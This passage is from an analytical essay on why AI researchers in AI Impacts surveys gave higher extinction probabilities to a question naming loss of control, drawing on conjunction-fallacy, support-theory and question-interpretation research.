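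In other problems in the paper, the added detail is a possible cause or motive, and there is no description for it to match. One was about Mr. F., chosen at random from a health survey of adult men. Of 115 students, 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. Another version asked about two unrelated men, with Mr. F. having had a heart attack and Mr. G. being over 55. The age detail was as likely to be true as before, but it no longer helped to explain the heart attack. Only 29% of 90 students made the error in this version. The link between age and heart attacks therefore seems to account for about half of the original errors. The rest must have come from something else, perhaps careless or random answers.

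The errors also depended on the form of the question. In one version, 147 students estimated the percentage of men who had had a heart attack and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one, and 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When 117 students instead estimated how many of 100 men belonged to each group, 25% made this error. The share fell to 11% among 360 students who also estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55 before considering the combination. Counting men may have made it easier for these students, who all answered both questions, to see that one group was inside the other. That wouldn't help someone who sees only one question.

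Adding a motive also made a murder seem more likely when separate groups judged the two versions. Students read about Mr. P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked four possible conclusions of a police investigation by likelihood. For 86 students, one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, and for another 85, it was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. The killing with a motive was ranked as more likely, with an average rank of 2.90 against 3.17 for the killing alone. In the first group, 23% thought Mr. P. was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict, compared with 50% in the group given the motive.

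Tversky and Kahneman concluded from this and similar problems that naming a cause tends to raise the judged probability if the cause is a reasonable explanation of the outcome, seems fairly likely, and doesn't immediately come to mind when people hear the outcome.

Both extinction questions name an outcome, but the control question also names a cause. Neither describes a particular AI system that loss of control could match in the way feminism matches the description of Linda. Respondents may have their own picture of AI, from films or from their work, and loss of control may match that. Tversky and Kahneman use "representativeness" for this kind of match and also for the relation between an outcome and something that tends to produce it. But the experiments that add a cause are a closer comparison than the Linda problem.

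### A flood, an invasion and an oil shock

In the experiments most like the survey, separate groups judged the probability of events in the following year. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about events in 1983. Half judged the probability of a massive flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people. The other half judged that of an earthquake in California causing a flood in which more than 1,000 people drown. The first event includes the second, as well as floods in other places and from other causes, but the students who judged the second gave higher probabilities.

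That July, 115 participants in an international congress on forecasting in Istanbul answered similar questions. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983. The other group judged how likely it was that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The paper doesn't give the size of each group. In another pair of questions, one was about a 30% drop in American oil consumption, and the other was about the same drop together with a dramatic increase in oil prices.

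| Event | Added cause | Participants, both versions | Estimate without the cause | Estimate with the cause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly flood | Earthquake in California | 245 students | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 |
| Break in US–Soviet relations | Invasion of Poland | 115 forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% | 3.4 |
| Drop in oil consumption | Increase in oil prices | 115 forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% | 1.6 |

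The estimates are geometric means, which are averages based on multiplying the answers instead of adding them. For example, the geometric mean of 1% and 9% is 3%, because 3 × 3 = 1 × 9. All three differences were statistically significant. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the oil effect was smaller than the Polish one because a large drop in consumption already makes people think of higher prices.

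The ratio of 3.4 can make the effect look larger than it was. Participants chose among nine probabilities, which included 0.1% and 0.5% but nothing in between, so moving up from 0.1% to the next choice multiplied an answer by five. On average, adding the invasion raised the forecasters' answers by less than one step. The direction of the effect is harder to dismiss. As the forum essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, nobody saw both versions, so the group asked only about a break in relations couldn't have taken the question to mean a break without an invasion.

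These participants were experts in forecasting, but not necessarily in Soviet policy. Most AI researchers know their subject but don't make forecasts for a living. Tversky and Kahneman also tested experts on the subject, 103 practicing internists, who ranked lists of symptoms from most to least likely. One problem described a patient with blood clots in the lung, for whom shortness of breath is typical and partial paralysis very atypical. In five such problems, some lists included only the atypical symptom and others only its combination with a typical one. The combinations had an average rank of 2.8 and the atypical symptoms alone 4.3, with 1 being the most likely, so medical knowledge did not prevent the error. But the added symptom fitted the diagnosis and did not cause the atypical one. Neither study combines expert knowledge of the subject with an added cause, as the survey does.

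Tversky and Kahneman also acknowledge that they designed their problems to produce these errors. Their experiments show that naming a cause can lead people, even professionals, to judge a narrower event more likely than a broader one, but they don't show how often this happens with questions written for other purposes.

### Paying more for less insurance

In a study of hypothetical purchases by Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, people also said they would pay more for narrower insurance. *Rediscovering Risk* (Johnson, 2004), which summarizes the results, reports that they would pay an average of about $14 for $100,000 of life insurance covering terrorism on a flight to London, but about $12 for the same amount covering death from any cause. For insurance against a hospital stay, they would pay about $89 if it covered disease,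 $70 if it covered accidents, and $42 if it covered a stay for any reason.

Johnson attributes this to memory. Terrorism is only a small part of "any cause", but it comes to mind much more easily. Hogarth (2002), in *Insurance and safety after September 11, 2001*, similarly argues that naming terrorism made it more salient and so made the risk seem greater.

The prices are inconsistent. A policy covering death from any cause pays out whenever the terrorism policy would, so it should be worth at least as much to anyone, however afraid of terrorism they are. But prices are weaker evidence than stated probabilities of how likely people think an event is, because prices also depend on how much people dislike the outcome, what they can afford and what they think insurance should cost. Someone might pay extra to relieve a fear of terrorism without believing that death from terrorism is more likely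 than death from any cause. The purchases were also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by naming too high a price.

Fear might nonetheless affect answers to the extinction questions. Hogarth describes research in which *dread*, a mixture of fear, lack of control and worry about catastrophe, influences how large a risk seems. The control question explicitly mentions a lack of control, so some respondents could have given a higher number out of dread, without thinking extinction was more likely. This is speculation, because we can't separate dread from belief using the survey's published figures.

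### Probable details and well-supported details

Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013), in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy*, offer a rival explanation. They argue that people overrate a combination when the evidence supports the added detail, whether or not that detail is very probable. Their term for this support is *inductive confirmation*. In the simplest version, evidence e confirms a claim h if it makes the claim more probable than it was before:

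P(h given e) > P(h)

Suppose that 5% of women Linda's age are active feminists and 95% own an umbrella. Suppose also that Linda's description raises the probability that she is an active feminist to 40% but doesn't change the probability that she owns an umbrella. She is then far more likely to own an umbrella than to be a feminist, but the description confirms only feminism. If people average the probabilities of the parts, or if the fallacy comes from random error, they should make more errors with "bank teller who owns an umbrella" than with "feminist bank teller". If the confirmation account is right, they should make fewer errors with the umbrella version.

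Tentori and colleagues ran four studies that varied the probability of the added detail and its confirmation separately, and the results consistently favored confirmation as the explanation. But a critic's experiments suggested that confirmation has at most a weak influence. In *How the conjunction fallacy is tied to probabilistic confirmation*, Tentori and Crupi (2012) argued that those results did not undermine their account, and supported this with new data.

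For Linda, this explanation is close to the original one, because a description usually confirms the details that fit it. The two explanations differ more when the added detail is a cause. Tversky and Kahneman thought a named cause should seem fairly likely in itself, while on the confirmation account even an unlikely cause could raise the answer if the evidence strongly supported it.

### How the control wording could raise an answer

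In the earlier example, a person's consistent answers are 8% to the general question and 6% to the control question. The 6% might come from a 20% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI and a 30% chance that this would end humanity if it happened, since 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The remaining 2% covers all other causes, such as deliberate misuse.

Someone who sees the general question has to think of these routes unaided, since "future AI advances" mentions none of them, and has many other topics to get through in the questionnaire. A respondent who overlooks some routes, or thinks of loss of control only vaguely, might answer 5%. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people who judge by scenarios tend to think an outcome is more likely when it follows from a series of likely steps than when it could happen in many unlikely ways, even if the two are equally probable. A catastrophe from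 unspecified AI advances may well seem like the second kind of outcome.

Examples of a narrow category can come to mind more easily than examples of a broader one, even when no story is involved. Tversky and Kahneman asked 52 people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and asked 53 others the same question about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The median estimate was 13.4 for the "ing" words and 4.7 for the words with "n" in sixth place, even though the second group includes every word in the first. People can recall words more easily from an ending than from a single letter near the end.

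With the control question, the imagined respondent can start by assuming loss of control and estimating how likely it would be to lead to extinction. They get 30%, which they still have to reduce because loss of control may never happen. Tversky and Kahneman propose that people *anchor* on the probability of an effect given its cause, meaning that they start from that figure and don't move far enough from it. The respondent might stop at 10% instead of 6%.

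The heart attack experiment supports this idea. The students who gave a higher percentage for being over 55 and having had a heart attack than for having had a heart attack gave the combination a mean estimate of 45%. Another 55 students estimated what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and their mean was 59%. The higher figure for this conditional question may have raised the first group's estimates, but the difference between the means shows that they hadn't simply answered the conditional question by mistake.

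In the example, the general answer is 3 points too low, at 5% instead of 8%, and the control answer is 4 points too high, at 10% instead of 6%. Either error alone would reverse the order, since 5% is below 6% and 8% is below 10%.

The confirmation account can also apply to the same respondent, though less directly, because the survey provides no description like Linda's and the outcome itself would have to serve as the evidence. If the respondent learned that AI had ended humanity, their probability for loss of control would rise from 20% to 75%, since loss of control accounts for 6 of the 8 percentage points of risk. The outcome strongly confirms the cause, and on this account that support could make the combination of the two seem more probable than it is.

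### How well the explanation fits the survey

In both the survey and the 1982 forecasts, separate groups judged a rare future event with or without a cause, and the version with the cause got higher answers. The effect looks smaller in the survey, where the control question's mean was about 1.3 times the general question's in 2022 and 1.2 times in 2023, compared with ratios of 1.4 to 3.4 in the forecasting experiments. These ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the survey figures are ordinary means and the forecasting figures are geometric means.

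We should expect a small effect if respondents already had the named cause in mind. By the conditions Tversky and Kahneman set out, loss of control is a reasonable explanation of extinction, and many researchers may consider it fairly likely. But it is also probably the best-known way AI might end humanity, and AI researchers have had plenty of opportunity to hear of others. This is a problem for AI Impacts' suggestion, because a more familiar story fits people's idea of an AI catastrophe better, but people are also more likely to think of it without help when they answer the general question.

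However, people can know a story without thinking of it at the right moment. The students in the flood experiment surely knew that people expected a large earthquake in California, but being reminded of it still raised their estimates. The oil question also produced an effect, even though the cause was fairly obvious. So familiarity might weaken the effect without removing it. But finding a small effect does little to support this explanation, because it allows for large effects too.

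The 100-year question provides a better check, because it narrows the general question by date without suggesting how extinction might happen. If the control question got higher answers because it suggested a way, the 100-year question should not have had that advantage. Its mean in 2023 was in fact 1.8 points below the general question's. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar contrast in another experiment, when they asked 96 students to rank the likelihood of possible results for Peter, a runner whose best time for the mile that season was 4:06. Nobody thought he was more likely to run it in under 4:00 than in under 4:06. But 76% ranked a fast second half together with a mile in under 4:00 as more likely than at least one of those two results. Details that only tighten a limit don't seem to mislead people in the same way as details that help to explain the result. This counts against the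 idea that any extra detail raises an answer, though it doesn't show that representativeness is the reason the control question got higher answers.

A more direct test would vary the cause named in the extinction questions, but nobody has run one. One version could name "deliberate misuse of future advanced AI systems" instead of loss of control. If naming any plausible cause raises people's answers, this version might also get a higher mean than the general question. If the familiar story of losing control matters most, naming misuse should raise answers less or not at all.

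Another version of the question could mention control without narrowing the event. Tversky and Kahneman did this with Linda. Separate groups each rated the probability of one statement on a scale from 1 to 9. "Bank teller" averaged 3.3 and "bank teller and active feminist" 4.5. "Bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" averaged 3.9, although it means the same as "bank teller". An extinction question about future AI advances, "whether or not humans can control them", would likewise describe the same event as the general question. If it got higher answers than the general question, mentioning control would be enough to raise them.

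## How does the list of alternatives change a probability?

To judge how probable extinction is, people have to weigh it against everything else that might happen. The general question and the control question don't list these alternatives, while the five-outcome question lists four other kinds of impact. In 2023, respondents gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a mean of 9% on the five-outcome question, compared with 16.2% for extinction on the general question. This is another reversal in the same survey, because "extremely bad" seems to be the broader outcome. Research on how people weigh an event against its alternatives may explain this reversal, and is also relevant to the higher answers to the control question.

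### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed the main theory in *Support Theory* (1994). They start from the idea that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain *support*, written s, which is the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. If either A or B must be true, but not both, the judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

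P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Two descriptions of the same event can have different support. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people gave a mean probability of 58% that a death in the United States was due to natural causes. Other people judged the probability of heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and any other natural cause (33%). These three cover all natural causes, but their probabilities add up to 73%.

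Naming the parts of an event instead of describing it as a whole is called *unpacking*. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give two reasons why it might increase support: it can remind people of possibilities they would otherwise have neglected, and it can make the ones they had already thought of more salient. They state the rule for an event A with two parts, A₁ and A₂, as follows:

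s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

The first step compares the whole with a single description that names both parts. For example, "Joe will fly to Miami this year for business or for pleasure" should have at least as much support as "Joe will fly to Miami this year". The second step compares that description with separate judgments of each part. Tversky and Koehler originally assumed that the description has the same support as the separately judged parts combined, but Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed this assumption in their 1997 revision of the theory.

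Unpacking the alternatives to an event also changes its judged probability. Brenner and Koehler use the example of five films nominated for an Oscar. Someone who judges one film's chances compares it with "not this film", and gives the other four too little weight because they aren't named. If people judge all five films this way, the probabilities typically add up to more than 100%. When people judge one named possibility against another, the probabilities usually do add up to 100%, so the excess isn't simply a bias toward whichever film the question is about. Researchers have found the same excess among experts and non-experts.

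### A car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) had found something similar 16 years earlier in *Fault Trees*. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches, to show why a car might not start. People who saw the full tree attributed about 8% of failures to its last branch, "all other problems". Another group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, to which the first group had attributed about 39% of failures. "All other problems" should therefore have risen to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%. People also thought a branch more important when the diagram presented it as two branches.

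The general question doesn't list any routes to extinction. A respondent who fails to think of one probably won't add enough probability for "all other routes" to make up for it.

### Can one part outscore the whole?

Ordinary unpacking alone cannot explain the control question's higher median, because the question names only one part of the event in the general question. That part would need more support than the whole event.

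Support theory allows this because the rule above sets an upper limit on the support for the whole but no lower limit, so s(A) can be smaller than s(A₁). Tversky and Koehler applied the theory to the flood experiment, in which mentioning an earthquake in California made a deadly flood seem more likely. They argued that people asked about a flood don't divide it into floods caused by a Californian earthquake and all other floods, so they overlook the evidence for the first kind.

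We can work out when this would happen with the extinction questions. Let C be a catastrophe through loss of control and M a catastrophe by any other route, such as misuse. Brenner and Koehler use a weight, w, for the fraction of the parts' total support that remains when people judge them as a group:

s(general) = w × (s(C) + s(M))

The general question has less support than the control question whenever w is smaller than C's share of the total, s(C) ÷ (s(C) + s(M)). If loss of control has three quarters of the support, a reversal requires people to overlook more than a quarter of the total when they read the general wording. If it has only half, they have to overlook more than half. (This assumes that the support for no catastrophe is the same for both questions.)

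So a reversal is much easier if one part dominates. No part did in the experiment on causes of death, where the largest, "other natural causes", got 33%, well below the 58% for natural causes as a whole. Loss of control may well dominate researchers' ideas of how AI could end humanity, in which case a modest amount of neglect would be enough for a reversal. But the theory doesn't specify how large w should be, so it would have been just as compatible with a higher median on the general question. The survey result therefore doesn't confirm it.

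Other experiments have produced the full reversal without adding a cause. In *How alike is it versus how likely is it* (1993), Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter gave people short descriptions of cases and lists of categories to rank, some of which contained others, as South America contains Brazil. People often ranked the smaller category as more probable than the larger one. They did so equally often when choosing which category to bet on, which to predict and which was most suitable. Preferring the more specific answer can be reasonable when judging suitability, but not when betting, because a bet on the larger category wins whenever a bet on the smaller one does. Bar-Hillel and Neter took this as support for representativeness.

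People can judge a part more likely than the whole even when the whole explicitly names that part. Rottenstreich, Brenner and Sood reported in *Similarity between hypotheses and evidence* (1999) that some "A or B" combinations have less support than A alone. For example, people who read a description of Linda found more support for "journalist" than for "journalist or realtor". This is more easily explained if people average the support for the parts than if they add it, because "realtor" fits the description badly and lowers the average.

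Averaging could also produce the survey's result. A respondent who finds loss of control plausible and the other routes far-fetched might answer the general question with a probability between the ones they would give to each. People showed this effect when they judged an individual by resemblance, but not when they judged how common something was, such as the proportion of Americans who are journalists. Extinction through AI is a single event with no known frequency, so people may judge it more as they judged Linda's job, but nobody has tested that with these questions.

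### When naming a part lowers the estimate

There is also evidence against support theory. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001), 162 students judged the probability of events described in different ways. One event involved Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". All three descriptions refer to the same event, since someone who hates any type of pet fits each of them.

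| Description | Mean estimate |
|---|---|
| No example named | 56.2% |
| Typical example named (tarantulas) | 57.3% |
| Untypical example named (horses) | 44.6% |

The means cover all the scenarios the researchers analyzed, including Sarah's. Naming a typical example made almost no difference, while naming an atypical one lowered the estimate by nearly 12 points. Under support theory, unpacking can't lower an estimate. Two more groups memorized a list of words containing the same examples, then answered the question that named none. Their means were 55.1% and 55.0%. So having an example in mind didn't change the estimate unless the question named it.

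Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern and concluded that support theory, as it stood, couldn't account for it. Rottenstreich had helped develop the theory. They argue that people interpret a category narrowly, as its typical members. Naming a typical member then adds nothing, while naming an atypical one makes people consider a case that seems unlikely. The theory's record on unpacking was also mixed. According to Hadjichristidis and colleagues, Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted that naming the parts would raise the estimate in three problems, and it did in two, including "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" compared with "homicide".

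Separate judgments of the parts can also add up to too little. *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, by Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, describes conditions in which this happens. When one group judges the probability that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and another judges the probability that gasoline freezes at a lower temperature than alcohol, their average answers add up to less than 100%, perhaps because most people can think of little evidence for either claim. Asking about one specific possibility therefore doesn't always inflate the probability people give it.

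If people do interpret categories narrowly, they could give the two extinction questions the same probability. Take the person whose consistent answers are 8% to the general question and 6% to the control question. If the general wording makes them think only of the typical AI catastrophe, and that is loss of control, they will leave out the two points for other routes and answer about 6% to both. Narrow interpretation alone would not make the control answer higher, but a small additional push, such as a vivid story of losing control, would then be enough.

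Asking whether future AI advances will cause extinction "through loss of control or in any other way" could help to distinguish between these accounts. According to support theory, answers should be at least as high as for the general question, and probably higher. If people already think of loss of control when they read the general question, the results of Sloman and colleagues suggest that the answers would hardly change.

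### Why five outcomes might produce lower answers

The five-outcome question unpacks the alternatives to catastrophe, while all the extinction questions leave them unstated. These are its results beside those of the general question, as reported by Grace and colleagues:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad", mean | 14% | 9% |
| General question, mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| "Extremely bad", share answering 10% or more | 48% | 38% |
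| General question, share answering 10% or more | – | 47% |

Sampling error can't plausibly explain the 2023 gap of 7.2 points between the means, which is more than 11 times the standard error of the general question's mean. The standard error of the five-outcome mean is probably smaller, because 2,704 people answered that question. Even the 100-year question had a mean about 5 points above that of "extremely bad". The medians don't show these differences, because they are equal, at 5%. Grace and colleagues point out that the answers to the different questions were close, and suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people imagined involved extinction or similar disempowerment. The medians fit that interpretation, but the means are much farther apart.

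Support theory predicts a gap in this direction. Suppose extinction has a support of 1 and "everything else" has a support of 5. The judged probability of extinction is then 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or about 17%. If naming four alternatives, such as "rapid growth in human flourishing", raises their total support to 10, the probability falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%, even though the respondent has learned nothing new about extinction. The support values are illustrative and were chosen to give probabilities near the survey's means.

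Another explanation is *partition dependence*, the tendency for people's probabilities to depend on how a question divides up the possibilities. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen propose in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) that people start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they believe. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even experts in decision analysis showed it. Fox and Clemen think it also explains part of the fault-tree result, since people who see fewer branches spread the full 100% over those branches.

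With five categories, an equal share is 20%. A question about a single event has two categories, happening and not happening, so an equal share is 50%. Suppose someone believes the probability of catastrophe is 5% but moves their answer a quarter of the way toward an equal share. They will answer 8.75% to the five-outcome question and 16.25% to the general question, again close to the 2023 means. Both answers are too high, but the second is much further off. Under support theory, by contrast, the answer to the five-outcome question could be about right, or even too low if the list named the good outcomes in more detail than the bad ones.

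A tendency to give each category an equal share of the probability can't explain why the control question got higher answers than the general question. Both questions have two categories, so this tendency would move both answers toward 50%, and a person who started with a lower probability for loss of control would still give the control question the lower answer.

The 2022 results are a problem for both explanations. The list was the same as in 2023, but the means were only 1.7 points apart. Under support theory, listing the alternatives would have roughly doubled their support in 2023 but increased it by only about a seventh in 2022. If respondents were instead drawn toward equal shares, they would have moved about a quarter of the way in 2023 but only about 6% of the way in 2022. Chance may account for some of this, because only 149 people answered the general question in 2022 and that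 year's gap could easily have been several points wider. But if the five-outcome answers varied about as much as the general ones, the 95% confidence interval for the gap ends just below 6 points, so it excludes a gap of 7.

The change of sample in 2023 probably doesn't explain the difference either, since Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample. Brenner and Koehler describe an effect that might have contributed, in which people neglect unnamed alternatives more when they have more evidence for every possibility. In an experiment about a murder with five suspects, the probabilities of guilt added up to even more when the case against every suspect was stronger. The 2023 survey followed a year of news about AI, including the launch of ChatGPT, which may have given researchers more evidence for both good and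 bad outcomes. But this could widen the gap only by raising the general answers relative to the five-outcome answers, and the general mean hardly rose, so something else must have lowered the five-outcome answers at the same time.

### Do the two questions cover the same thing?

The differences in wording mostly make the result harder to explain. The broader outcome should raise the probability of "extremely bad", and the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist should usually raise it too. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do. They should answer at least 10% to the five-outcome question, but only 8% to the general question, plus whatever risk they see from less capable AI. If that additional risk is large enough, they could consistently give a higher answer to the general question.

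The words "overall impact" could have the opposite effect, because they invite respondents to weigh benefits against harms. Someone might expect machines to take over all important decisions permanently while keeping people healthy and rich. They could count this as severe disempowerment in the general question and as "on balance good" in the five-outcome question. So a higher answer to the general question doesn't necessarily break the subset rule, whereas a higher answer to the control question would if people read both extinction questions literally.

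The survey's public data could be used to count such answers. In 2023, everyone was assigned the five-outcome question and only one extinction question, so a person's answer to the five-outcome question can be compared with their answer to an extinction question, but their answers to different extinction questions can't be compared. The published shares give a rough minimum. 47% of people answered at least 10% to the general question, and 38% gave "extremely bad" at least 10%. If the people who answered the general question gave typical five-outcome answers, at least 9% of them, or about 120 of 1,321, must have done the first without the second. The actual number could be much higher. Since nearly everyone answered the five-outcome question first, these people had already given a lower number for "extremely bad" when they reached the general question.

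An analyst could also use the pairs of answers to compare the two explanations. If everyone is pulled equally strongly toward equal shares, the general answer should be higher by about the same number of points whatever a person believes (7.5 points in the example above). If unlisted alternatives have half the support of listed ones, the difference should be small for people who think catastrophe very unlikely and large for people in the middle. Someone who gave "extremely bad" 1% would answer about 2% to the general question, while someone who gave it 30% would answer about 46%.

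## Did respondents read the narrower question differently?

The explanations so far assume that respondents understood both questions as AI Impacts meant them. If they didn't read the control question as part of the general one, they could give it a higher probability without contradicting themselves.

Respondents could have read the narrower question differently because AI Impacts didn't define "disempowerment" in the questionnaire or explain what counts as "causing" it. It did define other terms, such as "high-level machine intelligence" and "AI safety research".

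### Three other readings

Take again the respondent whose consistent answers are 8% to the general question and 6% to the control question. Suppose this time that they see a 30% chance that control will fail (F) and a 20% chance of the catastrophe (E) if it does. The control question as AI Impacts intended it asks for the probability of both:

P(F and E) = P(F) × P(E given F) = 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%

The other 2 points in the general answer are for other causes, as before.

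On the *conditional reading*, the respondent takes the failure as given and reports only P(E given F), which is 20%. The wording encourages this reading because "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" sounds like a fact, just as mentioning someone's inability to swim usually implies that they can't swim. The general question also assumes its cause, but this has little effect on the answers because few AI researchers doubt that AI will advance. Answers of 8% to the general question and 20% to the narrower one are consistent on this reading, since a catastrophe can be more probable given a failure of control than it is overall.

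On the *wider-outcome reading*, the control question makes people think of a broader range of catastrophes. Reading about humans being unable to control AI gets them thinking about a loss of power, whereas after reading about "future AI advances" they may notice the word "extinction" and pass over "disempowerment". If only 3 of the respondent's 8 percentage points are for literal extinction, they might answer 3% to the general question but still 6% to the control question.

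On the *direct-cause reading*, respondents leave human failure out of the general question. If a driver loses control of a fast car and crashes, most people would blame the driver, not advances in engine design. A respondent who thinks this way about AI would count only the 2% from other causes in the general question and put the 6% in the control question, so the two events would not overlap.

| Reading | General answer | Control answer |
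|---|---|---|
| As AI Impacts intended | 8% | 6% |
| Conditional | 8% | 20% |
| Wider outcome | 3% | 6% |
| Direct cause | 2% | 6% |

The conditional reading raises the control answer, while the other two lower the general answer. If people read the control question conditionally, the gap should be largest among respondents who think control is unlikely to fail. A researcher who sees a 1% chance that control fails, and a 50% chance that such a failure would be fatal, would answer 50% instead of 0.5%. Someone who is sure that control will fail would give the same answer on either reading. If the wider outcome is responsible, the gap should disappear when both questions are about literal extinction. If the direct-cause reading is responsible, a general question that explicitly includes human failure should get higher answers, while the control answers stay the same.

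If only a minority of respondents read the control question conditionally, that would be enough to produce the 2023 result. Suppose the question would have had a mean of 12% if everyone had read it as intended, and 40% if everyone had read it conditionally. The mean would then have reached the general question's 16.2% if about one respondent in seven had read it conditionally, and the actual 19.4% if about one in four had. The 40% is only a guess, but if it's roughly right, most respondents can't have read the question conditionally.

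### Evidence from the survey

Nobody has shown that respondents read the control question in any of these ways, but there is good evidence that they misread other questions. Before analyzing the 2022 survey, AI Impacts dropped some answers that were logically impossible in a way that implied a misunderstanding, such as a probability that fell as the number of years increased. Each person gave only one answer about extinction, so a similar check couldn't detect a misreading of that question.

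Differences in how people read the questions may also explain a bigger puzzle in the same survey. In 2023, respondents' combined forecasts gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should not be decades apart. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but their experience of testing questions suggested that some people might include physical work only when they think about occupations. Others might answer when employers will adopt the machines, although the question tells them to consider only feasibility. If some people overlooked that explicit instruction, respondents could also have read an undefined phrase in different ways.

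AI Impacts' most relevant check so far was to have people take the survey while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant. This should have revealed a reading that most people share, but with only a few testers it could easily have missed one that only a quarter of respondents adopt. AI Impacts describes the procedure but doesn't report what anyone said about the extinction questions.

Some respondents named outcomes other than extinction in their comments, which may be relevant to the wider-outcome reading. AI Impacts suggested that "extinction" may bring to mind different causes from "permanent and severe human disempowerment". If so, naming a cause may also draw attention to one of these outcomes more than the other. However, AI Impacts hasn't said which version of the question these respondents saw. The comments would support the wider-outcome reading only if disempowerment came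 up more often among people who answered the control question.

Another part of the 2023 survey counts slightly against this reading. In it, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, the journal version of the paper on the survey). When the scenarios are ranked by the share of respondents who chose "extreme concern", a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system whose goals were "not set right" came seventh, and AI systems with the wrong goals becoming powerful and reducing the role of humans in decisions came tenth. So researchers don't seem especially worried when they think of lost influence rather than a catastrophe. But a reduced role is much milder than permanent and severe disempowerment, and the ratings don't separate how likely a scenario is from how bad it would be.

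The questionnaire contains evidence for and against the conditional reading. When AI Impacts wanted respondents to assume something, it usually told them to, as in "Assume that HLMI will exist at some point" (HLMI is high-level machine intelligence). The control question has no such instruction, so a careful reader should not add an assumption. But nearly everyone first answered the five-outcome question, which does have one, and a hurried respondent might have kept making that assumption.

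People who discussed the results online had more time than respondents to think about the wording. One reader of the 2022 results interpreted the control question as AI Impacts intended, as asking for the probability that humans will both be unable to control AI and suffer the catastrophe as a result. Another called it a trick question. Neither proposed the conditional reading, but they were comparing the two questions side by side, which no respondent could do.

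### What do people mean by "probable"?

Psychologists have had a similar argument about Linda, the woman whom most people judge more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argue in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* that many of these people aren't making a mistake about probability, because they don't take "probability" in its mathematical sense. Listeners normally assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant. Linda's description would be irrelevant if the task were only to notice that feminist bank tellers are bank tellers, so people look for a meaning of "probability" that makes the description relevant, such as "plausibility".

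In a test of this, 18 students in Munich ranked the statements about Linda and then explained "probability" to an imaginary person who didn't know the word. Fifteen of the 18 broke the subset rule. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common one was "possibility". When 20 other students explained "frequency", 54 of their 55 explanations were mathematical, and none of these students broke the rule.

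In one study, 88% of students who ranked statements about Linda by probability broke the rule. In a later study, students read about 200 women who fit Linda's description. When they estimated how many of the women were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, 13% broke the rule. When they estimated the probabilities for Linda, who had been picked at random from the 200, 67% did. Tversky and Kahneman had attributed a similar drop in their heart attack problem to the mention of a definite number of people. Both versions here mention the 200 women, so mentioning a number can't explain the difference between 67% and 13%.

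People may also read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist" when it appears next to "feminist bank teller". Six of 17 students in the Munich study said they had read it this way.

### Adversaries run an experiment together

Hertwig also objected to the word "and". "We invited friends and colleagues" means that everyone in either group got an invitation. People who read "bank tellers and active feminists" the same way should give it a higher number than "bank tellers". In an unpublished study, Hertwig had found that the effect disappeared with "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Kahneman accepted that "and" can be ambiguous, but didn't believe this explained the results.

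Hertwig and Kahneman settled on an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents design experiments together and a neutral colleague, here Barbara Mellers, runs them. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) report the results in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit one description. Hertwig predicted that "bank tellers and are feminists" would get no higher numbers than "bank tellers", because the extra "are" rules out reading "and" as in "friends and colleagues". Kahneman predicted that it would get higher numbers. The experiments also varied how many unrelated categories, such as high school teachers, each student judged.

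| Description | One unrelated category | None | Five, ranked before estimating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | – |
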